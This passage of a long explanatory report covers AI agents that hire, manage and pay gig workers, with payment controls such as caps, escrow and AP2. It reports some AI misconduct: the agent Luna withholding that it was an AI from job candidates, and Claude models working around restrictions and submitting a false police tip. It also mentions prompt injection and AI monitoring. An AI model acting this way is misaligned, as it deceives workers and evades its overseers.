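Very few experiments examine an AI manager that assigns real jobs to real people. The closest work studies either the choices models make or how workers react when a model manages them.

In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026), 800 people and 21 language models played a manager who gives each project to either a human or an AI worker. The manager knew how accurate each worker was likely to be and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their other work. In the first experiment, with 200 participants, it took about 3.5 points of enjoyment to offset one point of accuracy. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, the human had to enjoy the project about 35 points more than their other work for participants to be equally likely to choose either worker. The human's dislike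 of a project affected the choice more than their enjoyment did.

The other 600 participants also learned whether each project had low, medium or high stakes. They treated one point of accuracy as worth about 3 points of enjoyment at low stakes and 6 at high stakes. The models' median increase was 18.1 points, compared with 3.2 for people. At high stakes, 11 of the 21 models gave enjoyment so little weight that it could never outweigh a difference in accuracy. At low stakes, most of the models gave enjoyment more weight than people did.

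This suggests that the wording of a firm's instructions could affect who gets which work. If a firm describes every errand as critical, its agent may ignore what workers want. But Collins and colleagues studied hypothetical choices between a person and an AI, not between two people. Enjoyment is also only one part of treating a worker well.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment on Mechanical Turk that found no significant difference in performance, motivation or perceived fairness between workers managed by AI and those managed by humans. People surveyed in the same research strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. People may get used to an AI manager once they have one, or a short online task may be too minor for them to object to being managed by AI.

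*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) followed people through three rounds of the same task. Under one of its two AI managers, workers came to feel less fairly treated and became less motivated. The study found no credible fall in motivation under the other AI manager or under a human and an AI together. People who felt unfairly treated in one round were less motivated in the next, but this link was weaker under the first AI manager than under a human one. A firm therefore needs someone to check the assignments themselves, rather than waiting for poor work or complaints to reveal unfair treatment.

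### Looking for unfairness and overload

The applicants an agent removed deserve more attention than the ones it ranked first. A minimum of 20 reviews shuts out newcomers, who then can't earn the reviews they need. A distance limit may exclude whole neighbourhoods. The owner should read each filter and count how many people it removed. If one filter removed 80 of 100 applicants, she can ask whether the task needs it.

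Patterns are hard to see in a single errand. Suppose 40 people apply for ten jobs, 20 from each of two ethnic groups, and the agent hires seven from one group and three from the other. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 27% of the time. If the same rates held over ten errands, with 70 hires from one group and 30 from the other, the split would be very unlikely to happen by chance. So the firm should pool its records before deciding whether the agent is fair.

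The firm often won't know applicants' ethnicity and may not want to collect it. It can instead run the ranking twice on the same profiles, changing only the names or photographs. If the order changes, the agent is using the name or photograph, which it shouldn't. A stable order doesn't rule out discrimination through a substitute for ethnicity, such as postcode.

An agent that ranks workers can overload those at the top. If Ana has the best reviews in the region, the agent may offer her five visits that each look feasible alone but would take eleven hours together. The software should add up each person's working and travel time, including jobs assigned by the firm's other agents, and require a reviewer's approval before the total exceeds a limit. It can't count work for other clients, so the agent should also ask in each offer whether she has time.

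An AI manager can also fail to assign enough people. Luna, an AI agent from Andon Labs, runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. According to Claw Times, which cites Business Insider, Luna botched the staff schedule the day after the grand opening and had to email employees to ask whether anyone could come in. A check for empty shifts the day before would have given a human manager time to fill them. Marketplace workers who lose a booking normally lose the money. Luna's staff had some protection from such mistakes because, as Fortune (2026) reports, Andon Labs formally employs them with guaranteed pay.

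### Reassigning work

A dispatcher is a person who watches assigned jobs and gives them to someone else when necessary. For each shop she needs the worker's name, whether they have accepted, when they last replied, and one or two people who could take over. She also needs the power to cancel an offer, make another and pay someone for a wasted trip.

Suppose it is noon on Wednesday, the photographs are due at six, and the photographer for shop 7 has been silent since Tuesday. The dispatcher first stops the agent from acting on that job, so that they don't both find a replacement. She tries to reach the photographer by the fastest channel and sets a short deadline for a reply, say half an hour. If the photographer doesn't reply, she withdraws the booking, offers the visit to the next person and records the reason. The agent also has to follow that record. Otherwise it might rank the silent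 photographer first again and undo her decision.

She may prefer to book the second photographer without waiting. If the first has an even chance of failing and the second is reliable, a spare $35 visit is worth buying when a missing picture would cost the firm more than $70. The firm should then pay both photographers if both turn up.

The dispatcher should know what the first worker agreed to. ConductAtlas notes that due dates on Upwork Now are only informational unless the contract explicitly includes them, so a photographer who misses the agent's date may not have broken any promise. Late changes can also cost workers money. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers of WIRED took a cab to collect flyers for a RentAHuman job. His contact changed the meeting point during the ride, then told him to come back that afternoon because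 the flyers weren't ready. Before changing a job, a dispatcher should find out whether the worker has set out.

### Workers as a further check

The photographer at 12 Mill Street may be the only person involved in the errand who sees the place. She can tell that the shop has moved, that the best angle is from a private roof, or that the owner doesn't want pictures taken. None of this appears on an approval screen. But she can act as a check only if she knows who is giving the instructions, can ask a person about them, and can refuse without being worse off.

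Workers could learn almost nothing about the client from RentAHuman's early labels. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of the 303 postings were labelled as coming from a human, including all 99 from programmatic channels. One MCP account had posted under three names. Labelling may have improved a little since, because some of the listings YeckehZaare collected in May named an agent or bot as the requester. The marketplace already records the channel each posting came through, so it could easily show this to workers. A label such as "posted through MCP" would be more accurate than "posted by an AI", because a person may have written the task.

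Upwork goes further. Its terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas, require a standard label on posts, messages and invitations written by an agent, and users may not hide or remove it. ConductAtlas reports that the July revision kept the requirement to attribute such content.

It is risky to let the agent decide whether to disclose that it is an AI. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account, reports that Luna chose not to tell job candidates it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. Disclosure may put some applicants off. The 2025 review of AI and jobs reports that people feel they have lower status under an algorithm than under a human manager, and find the same supportive message less empathetic when it carries an AI label. Operators who gain applicants by not disclosing have a reason to stay quiet,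 so the marketplace should attach the label itself.

A worker with doubts also needs a way to reach a person. When Rogers hesitated over a $110 job delivering flowers and marketing materials, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. Software could prevent this by allowing the agent one reminder and then passing the conversation to the operator. If the worker asks for a person or mentions danger, private property or the law, the software should pass the conversation on immediately, and the agent should not press for an answer in the meantime.

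Mindrift, a platform for freelance work on training AI, shows freelancers the category of sensitive material before they start. They choose the categories they are comfortable with and can skip any task without penalty. They also have a direct line for questions, and the company limits the hours they spend on such material each day.

If an agent ranks workers, refusing a task "without penalty" has to mean that the refusal doesn't lower the worker's ranking. If the agent favours people who accept most offers, a photographer who refuses to climb onto a roof will get fewer offers later, even though nobody decided to punish her. The software should leave refusals over safety, legality or privacy out of the score and send them to a reviewer, because three photographers refusing the same task is good evidence that something is wrong with it.

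Workers can also report a task to the marketplace. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* points them to a "Report this HIT" link (a HIT is a task on the site). A report can protect workers who would otherwise take the task later, but the worker who reports it may already have spent time on it.

Workers find it harder to refuse tasks when money is involved. On RentAHuman, one of the researchers applied for a small social media job, completed it and sent proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 postings marked complete, 35 showed no filled openings. Clients may have taken free work from applicants, or they may have closed postings they never used. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that escrow should stop clients from closing a task after people apply unless the client pays or formally rejects the applicants.

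The owner can remove some of the pressure herself. If photographers earn $35 only for a picture, one who finds that the shop has moved has a reason to photograph whatever is now at the address. The owner could offer the same $35 for a report that the address is wrong or the visit is unsafe, with a photograph of the street as proof. This would cost the firm at most the price of one visit, and the first report could stop the other nine photographers from setting out with last year's list.

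## Limiting and approving what an agent pays

If the owner promises each of ten photographers $35, whether for a picture or for a report that the address is wrong, her agent has to be able to pay out $350 but not $3,500. Simple software limits can prevent most overpayment, and a person needs to step in at only a few points as money moves from the firm's account to the photographer's.

### A separate balance and two kinds of cap

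The owner can start by limiting the agent to a prepaid card or separate account that holds $350 plus any marketplace fee. The agent can then lose no more than that, even if every other control fails. This limit fails if the account refills automatically or allows an overdraft, or if the agent can log in to the main account.

A cap per payment catches a single large error, such as a misplaced decimal point that turns $35 into $350. It doesn't limit the number of payments, so it would let through the mistaken order for 100 visits:

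| Payment | Amount | Running total | $50 cap per payment | $350 cap on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $35 | $35 | Passes | Passes |
| 10th | $35 | $350 | Passes | Passes |
| 11th | $35 | $385 | Passes | Stops |
| 100th | $35 | $3,500 | Passes | Stops |

Both caps also need room for fees. With RentAHuman's 18%, each visit costs $41.30, so a $40 cap would block the whole errand.

A cap on total spending is harder to build because the software has to track what the agent has already spent. Suppose the cap is $350, and an agent that has spent $315 sends two $35 payments at the same moment. If the software checks both payments before recording either, it approves both, and the firm spends $385. To prevent this, the software should reserve the money before it sends a payment and release the reservation only if the payment fails.

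The software should reserve the money when the agent makes an offer. If it checks only the final payments, the agent could still hire 100 photographers, and the cap would block payment to 90 of them after they had done the work. Reserving $35 with each offer prevents this because the software would block the eleventh offer.

Caps that reset can also allow more spending than the owner expects. A monthly cap of $350 allows $350 on 31 March and another $350 on 1 April, so a one-off errand needs a cap that never resets. Changing a cap used to cause a similar problem at Dakota, which provides payment accounts and wallets to businesses. According to Dakota's *Amend a mandate*, customers could change an agent's limit only by cancelling the old permission and creating a new one, which reset the agent's recorded spending to zero. Past spending now counts toward the new limit, so an agent that has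 used $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit has $11,000 left when its customer raises the limit to $20,000.

### Approved payees and a second approver

A list of approved payees limits where the agent can send money. Without one, somebody who had broken into a photographer's email might get the agent to send her fee to a different account. But on Monday night the owner doesn't yet know who the photographers will be. The owner can approve the marketplace as the only payee and let it pass the money on. The list then prevents the agent from paying anyone outside the marketplace, but it doesn't restrict which worker receives the money.

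Adding a payee can also raise the total the agent can spend. Under Dakota's rules, each payee has a separate budget unless the permission includes an overall limit. With ten photographers at $35 each, the agent can spend $350. If someone adds ten more names, it can spend $700, although nobody has changed an amount. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the permission limits the total amount or the total number of payments.

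For larger sums, firms have long required one person to prepare a payment and another to approve it. Banks call this "maker-checker" or the "four-eyes principle". The maker enters the recipient and the amount. The checker compares them with the invoice and either releases the payment or sends it back. A thief then needs an accomplice, and the checker may catch the maker's honest mistakes.

When an agent prepares payments, the agent is the maker and a person should be the checker. The checker needs some evidence that didn't come from the agent, such as her own list of addresses. Otherwise, she is only checking whether the agent's summary is consistent with itself. Dakota applies this rule to spending permissions by requiring a recognised signer other than the one a permission covers to approve, change or cancel it. But the software can only confirm that the two signing keys differ, so a firm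 could satisfy the rule without involving a person by giving one key to its hiring agent and the other to its bookkeeping agent.

Extra approvers don't help if they all misunderstand the same screen. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company. It sent them almost $900 million, enough to repay the whole loan. All three people who approved the payment believed a setting in the software would keep the principal inside the bank. An approval screen should therefore show the total that will leave the account, not just the settings that produce it.

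A $35 payment is too small to justify a second approver. In the earlier example, even one review paid for itself only at much larger amounts. The owner might require a second approver for raising the errand's cap, adding a payee outside the marketplace, or making any single payment above $1,000.

### Escrow and release on proof of work

With escrow, the firm decides twice, when it deposits the money and when it releases it. The photographer can see that the money exists before she travels, and the firm can still object if no picture arrives. Money in escrow should count towards the cap on the total, because the firm has already promised it.

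To release the money on proof of work, the firm has to define what counts as proof. For a picture of a shopfront, software can check that it arrived on time, that its location data matches Mill Street, and that nobody has submitted the same file before. A worker could still pass these checks by editing the location data or sending last year's picture, so the firm might also ask for a handwritten job number in the frame.

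An honest photographer can also fail these checks, for instance because her phone doesn't record locations. If the software wrongly accepts a picture, the firm loses $35, but if it wrongly rejects one, the photographer loses her pay for the trip. It would be fair to let the software release money when a picture passes and have a person review every failure.

That person also needs a deadline, because an absent owner can otherwise leave a worker unpaid, as on OpenTrain. The firm could adapt RentAHuman's automatic release of payment by having its software pay photographers two days after they submit a picture, unless a reviewer has objected.

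### Signed permissions: the Agent Payments Protocol

The business that receives an agent's payment can't see a cap set in the firm's own software, so it can't tell whether the agent had permission to spend the money. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, records the permission in a signed document that others can check. Google released version 0.2, which covers purchases made while the user is absent, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the announcement to 28 April 2026.

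Each purchase in AP2 has two permissions, called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card or account, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user must approve both on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. Otherwise a faulty or manipulated agent could display one price and get a signature for another.

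When the user is present, a purchase goes through these steps:

1. The agent puts together an order, and the merchant signs the final version with its price.
2. The trusted surface shows the order and the payment to the user.
3. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates with the user's key.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the company that holds the user's card details. The provider checks it and returns a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for this purchase.
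5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with its own order and has its payment processor take the money.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

When the user will be absent, she cannot see the final order, so she signs "open" mandates that set limits instead of exact terms. They also contain the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them. When the agent later finds an order within the limits, it fills in "closed" mandates with the exact terms, signs those with its own key and sends both the open and closed mandates.

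AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example in which a user lets an agent spend up to $200 on one pair of gold sneakers, from one shop, within an hour. The agent buys them for $199. If the shop had been unsure what the user wanted, it could have returned an error that required her to come back and approve the final order.

The merchant checks that the order matches the one it signed and stays within the user's limits on items and merchants. The credential provider checks the amount, the payee and the other payment limits, and the processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The agent shows each party only the limits that party needs to check, so the merchant doesn't have to learn that the user would have paid $200.

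AP2 requires ordinary code to carry out all of these checks, even at a merchant that uses AI agents. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which instructions in the text an agent reads take over the agent. They therefore treat every agent as a possible attacker. A hijacked agent could still make a poor purchase, but only from the permitted merchants and within the limits.

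In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are good evidence of what the user approved and what each company received. They can't show whether she read the screen carefully. AP2 also leaves others to decide who bears the loss.

### Paying for work with a signed permission

For ten separate $35 payments with RentAHuman's fee added, the limits listed in AP2's *Payment Mandate* could be filled in like this:

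| AP2 limit | Entry for the shopfront errand |
|---|---|
| Amount range | At most $41.30 per payment |
| Budget | At most $413 in total |
| Agent recurrence | On demand, at most 10 times |
| Allowed payees | The marketplace |
| Allowed payment instruments | The errand's prepaid card |
| Execution date | No later than Friday |

To enforce the budget, a payment company has to record everything the agent has spent under the permission. Restricting the agent to one card helps, because a single provider can then track all the spending.

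Developers should also test which unit each limit uses. The specification defines the amount range in cents, but its short example uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. The budget's definition doesn't give a unit, and its example is 1000.00. A developer who entered $413 as 41300 in both places might authorise a budget of $41,300.

AP2's rules for orders fit this errand less well. A checkout mandate can limit the merchants, the items and their quantities, but AP2 doesn't support splitting one list of items across several orders. So the owner would have to sign a separate pair of mandates for each visit, or the marketplace would have to sell all ten visits as a single order. A single order for $413 would be better. If the trusted surface showed all ten addresses, she would also approve the plan by signing.

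AP2 can therefore express payment for work if a marketplace sells the work like a product. The marketplace could list "one photograph of 12 Mill Street" as an item with an ID and a price, and AP2 lets merchants add any other details to the order. But none of the standard limits makes payment conditional on the work being done, or done well. The execution date can delay a payment until Friday, for example, but can't make it conditional on the photograph arriving by then.

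Developers may add new kinds of limit, so a marketplace could define one that requires a signed statement that the client has accepted the work. Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026) propose something similar for Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's format for recording what a user has authorised an agent to do. They point out that such permissions describe only the transaction, and they propose adding conditions about the outside world at the moment of payment. Their document is an individual draft, not an adopted standard. For now, a firm could use AP2 to put money into escrow and leave its release to the marketplace.

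### Cards and wallets for agents

Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes. In Visa Intelligent Commerce, the user approves a purchase instruction, and a registered agent receives a token instead of the card number. The user confirms with a passkey, a login credential stored on her phone or computer. If she can't set one up, the agent can't create a purchase instruction unless Visa has specifically approved that use. According to Visa, the agent can enter the payment details on a merchant's ordinary guest checkout page, so the marketplace might not need new software.

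Most of the published examples involve shopping. Cybersource's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), from a payments company that Visa owns, gives the examples of school supplies for under $100, running shoes for up to $150 and a flight for up to $350. However, Basis Theory's *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, the documentation for a service that gives agents card tokens, includes paying for services among its uses.

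Mastercard's example for Agent Pay for Machines is closer to the shopfront errand. A coffee shop owner asks an agent to put the business online. The agent finds suppliers of photographs, text, a web address and hosting, and presents a plan with an estimated budget. The owner approves the plan by setting a spending limit, and the agent then pays the suppliers without asking again. Mastercard guarantees settlement to the suppliers but describes no step in which the owner accepts the photographs before the agent pays for them.

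A virtual card is a simpler option. A firm creates the card number for one purpose and can cancel it without affecting its other cards. Visa offers a rule for business cards that caps the amount spent and the number of payments over a range of dates, so the owner could allow up to $413 and ten payments between Monday and Friday. The marketplace doesn't need to support any agent protocol for the rule to work, so a virtual card is probably the easiest option for a small firm.

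Dakota's spending permissions, which are still in early access, work with wallets that hold stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. Their limits are more detailed than a typical card's:

| Product | What a person approves | Main limits | Use for the shopfront errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The final order, or limits set beforehand | Items, amount, total, payees, number of payments, dates | Funding escrow on a marketplace that supports AP2 |
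| Visa Intelligent Commerce | A purchase instruction | Spending limit | Paying at the marketplace's checkout |
| Mastercard Agent Pay for Machines | A plan and its budget | Spending limit | Paying suppliers that take part |
| Virtual card with Visa's rule | The card's settings | Total and number of payments over a range of dates | Paying any marketplace that takes cards |
| Dakota wallet | A permission, through a second signer | Amount per payment, total, number of payments, payees | Paying photographers in stablecoins |

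The rules for cards could still change. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, was asking for comments on a framework for agents until 30 September, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*. Some of the new guarantees protect the seller rather than the firm whose agent is paying. The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa* describes a money-back guarantee for merchants against risks specific to agents.

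### A tool for requesting approval

Fintoc, a Chilean payments company, gives agents a tool solely for requesting a person's approval. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the guide to Fintoc's MCP server, describes the tool, `fintoc_request_write_approval`, which covers up to 50 calls to the same operation. The agent submits an entry for each call with its exact inputs. Fintoc checks that the agent may run the operation, then shows the user all the entries in one form. If the user approves, the agent receives an approval ID, which it must include with each call, along with the entry's number and exact inputs.

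Each entry can run only once, and repeating a call returns the earlier result, so a dropped connection can't cause a duplicate. The approval expires after 15 minutes. This design would suit ten payments to photographers well, because the owner could read all the names and amounts on one screen and the agent couldn't change them afterwards.

But the form appears only if the agent's software can display it. On other software, the agent carries out the operations without approval. A firm that relied on the form could lose it just by switching software. Refusing the call in that case, as Körbächer recommends for MCP servers in general, would be safer.

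Fintoc limits the damage an agent can do by leaving out some operations. Its server can create refunds but can't pay an invoice or send a transfer, so an agent using it couldn't pay the photographers. The server can also invite new users to the firm's account if the owner allows it. She should withhold that permission, because an agent that can add users might be able to create its own second approver. Fintoc added the approval tool later. An earlier version of its guide only recommended that users turn on confirmation in their own software.

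### What a firm can recover

How much a firm can recover depends on the payment method and on the type of mistake:

| Mistake | Card | Bank transfer | Stablecoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays for one visit twice | Dispute the duplicate charge | Reverse it within days on some systems; otherwise ask for it back | Ask for it back |
| The photographer never goes | Dispute the charge, since nobody provided the service | Ask for it back, or sue | Ask for it back, or sue |
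| The photographer goes to the wrong address the agent gave her | No good grounds | No good grounds | No good grounds |

Cards offer the most protection. The cardholder usually has several months to ask her bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant while the two sides present their evidence. But the merchant in this case is the marketplace, not the photographer, and a firm that often disputes charges may lose its account there.

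According to Cybersource, passkeys can make a payment eligible for a liability shift, which generally means the card's issuer bears the cost of fraud instead of the merchant. The shift doesn't help a firm whose own agent made an authorised payment by mistake.

On ACH, the network for ordinary bank transfers in the US, the sender can reverse a payment within five banking days if it was a duplicate, had the wrong amount or went to the wrong person. But the money may already be gone. Wires and instant transfers are normally final, so the bank can only ask the recipient to return the money. If the recipient refuses, the sender may have to sue, which wouldn't make sense for a $35 payment. When some of Revlon's lenders refused to return money that Citibank had sent by mistake, the bank had to wait two years for an appeals court to rule that it could recover about $500 million.

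The sender of a stablecoin can't recall a completed transfer. Some issuers can freeze tokens, but they do so mainly in response to crime or legal orders, and freezing tokens doesn't return them. Escrow keeps the money recoverable until it is released, so it is most useful with payment methods that offer the least protection afterwards. A firm that pays in stablecoins should also set lower caps and check the recipient more carefully.

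### Late and reversed payments

A payment that a firm can easily reverse is also less secure for the worker. Suppose the photographer spends $8 on fares and two hours on the visit. If she receives the $35 payment, she keeps $27. If the firm reverses it a month later, she has lost the $8 and the two hours, and she may already have spent the $35. The reversal could then overdraw her account, or the marketplace might deduct the money from her pay for the next job.

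Late payment is a smaller loss, but it can prevent a worker from taking more work. A photographer who needs Monday's $35 to pay for Tuesday's fares can't wait a week for a reviewer to approve the payment. The law often gives her little help. New York's Freelance Isn't Free Act sets a default deadline of 30 days for paying freelancers, but only for work worth at least $800.

Spending controls can themselves cause these delays. Dakota warns that if a customer lowers a limit below what the agent has already spent, the agent can't pay anyone for the rest of the period. An owner who does this on Wednesday to prevent new hires would also block payment for that day's photographs, unless the money was already in escrow. Her software should have separate switches for new offers and for payments the firm already owes.

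The firm should also separate its own mistakes from the worker's. It can reasonably recover a duplicate payment, or money for a visit that never happened. But if the agent gave the photographer last year's address and she went there, she did the job she accepted, so the firm owes her the $35 even though the picture is useless.

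## Stopping an agent, undoing its decisions and dismissing workers

Paying the photographer who went to last year's address settles the firm's debt to her, but the agent may still be sending people to the other addresses on the old list. The owner can intervene in several ways, from making a minor correction to ending the errand. These interventions all act on software, money or agreements, so a photographer already on a train will carry on until somebody reaches her.

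### Six ways to intervene

The table runs from the mildest override to the strongest.

| Override | What it stops | What continues | What the firm owes workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an instruction | The same mistake in the agent's next actions | Bookings and visits based on the old instruction | Full pay for work done under the old instruction |
| Pause new offers | Further hires | Existing bookings, messages and payments | The agreed pay, on time |
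| Withdraw postings | New applications | Bookings already made from those postings | A prompt answer to applicants, and pay for any work the firm let them begin |
| Revoke the agent's keys | Every action that needs those keys | Bookings, the marketplace's payment deadlines, and anything the agent can do with other keys | Everything already promised, and a person to contact |
| Freeze escrow | Release of the money | The work itself and the worker's expenses | A quick decision, and immediate payment of any sum not in dispute |
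| End contracts | The remaining work | Trips by workers who haven't seen the message | Pay for finished work, and for time and travel already spent |

The last column is what fair dealing requires. A contract, the marketplace's rules or the law on dismissal and account suspension may require more.

A correction changes only what the agent does next. If the owner sends this year's address list on Wednesday, the agent can use it for the next offer, but everyone booked on Tuesday still has the old addresses. She should ask the agent for a list of every message that used the old ones and check that each person gets a correction. In a long job, her message can also drop out of the text the model works from, so replacing the address file that the software reads is safer than relying on the chat.

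To pause new offers, the firm can change its software's rule for `rent_human` from "ask a person" to "deny". The pause also has to cancel unused approvals and retries, and cover any helper agents. Otherwise, the software could retry an offer that the owner approved before the pause, after a dropped connection, and a photographer could receive a booking when the owner thought she had stopped them all.

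Withdrawing a posting leaves applicants unsure whether the job is still available. Some may be keeping time free for it, and a few may have already started, like the researcher who finished a RentAHuman job although the client never accepted their application. The firm should tell applicants that it has withdrawn the job and ask whether any of them have started work.

Revoking a key works whatever the model produces, because the marketplace refuses calls without a valid one. But an agent usually has several ways to act. If the owner revokes only the marketplace key, an agent with email access can still send photographers new instructions, and one with a saved card can still buy things. Before she revokes anything, she should save a list of bookings and phone numbers and check that she can log in to the marketplace account herself, because an agent that registered its own account may be the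 only one with access to it.

Stopping the agent can also leave workers without anyone to authorise what they do. In June 2026 two members of a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division visited Andon Market, the San Francisco shop run by the AI agent Luna, and tried to buy something while Luna was offline. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the employee on duty couldn't accept cash, a card or an online payment, because nobody had authorised it. The visitors then spent about two weeks exchanging emails to get their mugs. A firm that can switch off its agent needs to name a person to take over the agent's decisions when it goes offline.

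### Disputes and frozen escrow

RentAHuman freezes escrow only if the client opens a dispute before the automatic release, so the owner has until Friday to dispute a job due on Wednesday.

Opening a dispute is appropriate when there is disagreement about whether the worker did the job. If two photographers submit the same picture, the owner has a good reason to freeze both payments while she finds out who took it. She has no such reason if the agent gave a photographer the wrong address, and the photographer would probably win the dispute because the message containing that address is evidence of the agent's mistake.

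The owner should open a separate dispute for each doubtful visit rather than freeze the whole errand. With two pictures in question, that holds back $70 and lets the other $280 be paid on time. The evidence is also simpler, since it consists of the instructions as the worker received them, the file she submitted and any messages about it.

Her software should require a person's approval before the agent opens a dispute. An agent with a faulty test for valid photographs could freeze ten people's pay at once, even though freezing money looks cautious because none leaves the firm's account.

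### A stop halfway through the errand

At 1 p.m. on Wednesday, five hours before the deadline, the owner opens the first four photographs and finds that the agent used last year's list. Four visits are finished, two photographers are travelling, and four more have accepted the job but not left.

She first stops the agent from making offers or sending messages, so that it can't contradict her. She leaves payments running, because the firm owes money to the people who have finished. Next she phones the two travellers, because RentAHuman limits notification emails and a written message might not reach them in time. The four who haven't set out can wait a few minutes. She then checks the new list herself before giving anyone an address from it.

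How much the firm pays now depends on whether it still wants the pictures. To use invented figures, it might pay each traveller $10 extra for a detour, or $10 for each cancelled booking where the photographer hasn't left home.

| Photographers | Abandon the errand | Finish it at the right addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 finished | $140 | $140, plus $140 for new visits |
| 2 travelling | $70 | $70, plus $20 for the detours |
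| 4 not yet started | $40 | $140 |
| Total | $250 | $510 |

Abandoning the errand costs $250 and produces no usable picture. Finishing it costs $160 more than the original $350, if everyone agrees to the changes and can get there by six. Reaching the two travellers by phone saves $50, because they would otherwise complete the wrong visits and the owner would need to buy two more at $35 each.

RentAHuman's 18% fee would bring the full cost of finishing to $601.80. The errand's cap is $413, so the agent can't finish until the owner raises the cap by $188.80. This is a good time for the owner to decide whether to continue, because the extra money would go to an agent that has just made an expensive mistake. She may prefer to book the remaining visits herself.

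When she restarts the agent, its records still list four completed visits. Unless she marks them as wrong, it may report those shops as finished, or reject the photographs and refuse to pay.

### Noticing in time

The owner could have stopped the errand more cheaply at 9 a.m., before anyone had travelled, but she had no reason to then. The speed of the stop matters much less than when she has a reason to order it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Stopping the model would not stop a photographer who received her instructions that morning from travelling, or cancel a booking already confirmed on a marketplace.

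Somebody also has to order the agent to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, and stops the run if staff can't clear the alert in that window. That is quick for a human organisation, but an agent can send ten offers in seconds, so they may go out before anyone steps in.

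Even an AI developer can take far longer to notice. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

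In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (October 2026) report that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". That delay is about thirty times the length of the shopfront errand. After two months, every photographer would have made the trip, the escrow would have paid out, and part of the period for disputing a card payment would have passed.

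In a similar earlier review, Anthropic began reading transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026 and stopped all the evaluations the same day. The earliest incidents it found had happened in April. The models in those tests ran without the monitoring that Anthropic normally uses for its public products, so the delay is weak evidence of how quickly that monitoring would detect an incident. Still, the case shows that a company can keep a complete record of an agent's actions for months without anyone reading the parts that show something went wrong.

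An agent that works around restrictions might respond to a blocked booking by trying a different tool or marketplace. An owner who suspects this should revoke the agent's keys instead of sending it another instruction.

A small firm can shorten the delay by arranging the work so that mistakes appear early. The agent could send one photographer on Tuesday morning and hold the other nine until the owner has seen the picture. With last year's list, the firm would have wasted one visit instead of four, although waiting would have used up half a day. The software could also alert her whenever someone reports a wrong address or a worker refuses a job.

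An agent's failure to act is harder to notice because the software has no tool call to check. This was the main difficulty at Andon Market.

### What Luna could do at Andon Market

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave the agent Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. It managed them by phone and email and could watch them through security cameras. Moneywise reports that Luna updated the employee handbook after seeing an employee on a smartphone during a quiet period. An agent with these powers can change the terms of people's work without spending money, so a spending limit does not protect them from such changes.

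Luna recruited by advertising on the jobs site Indeed and holding about 20 interviews over Google Meet with its camera off, according to News Anyway. The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes, and some applicants received an offer after only one call. Luna turned down students of computer science and physics because they had no retail experience. It didn't always volunteer that it was an AI, but when one applicant remarked on the camera, it replied that it was an AI and had no face.

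Luna also tried to hire a painter for the storefront and picked one in Afghanistan. The Next Web attributes this to a location menu on the review site Yelp, where Luna apparently didn't get past the entries starting with A. Software that compared the painter's country with the shop's could have rejected the choice without involving a person.

A separate monitoring system continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its basic instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule. Staff can then intervene through Slack, a workplace messaging service. Such a monitor is useful against forbidden purchases, but it would probably miss an AI manager that accepts one excuse after another, since each reply is polite and permitted.

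The strongest protection is the staff's employment contract with Andon Labs, which gives them full legal rights. In its launch post, quoted by Fortune, the lab promised that no one's livelihood would depend on "an AI's judgment alone". Luna can recommend a dismissal, but only the lab can dismiss someone. The lab also takes responsibility for Luna's mistakes as a manager. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Luna once approved shifts for someone on seven consecutive days, which could have exposed the lab to liability under California labour law.

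### Seventeen late arrivals

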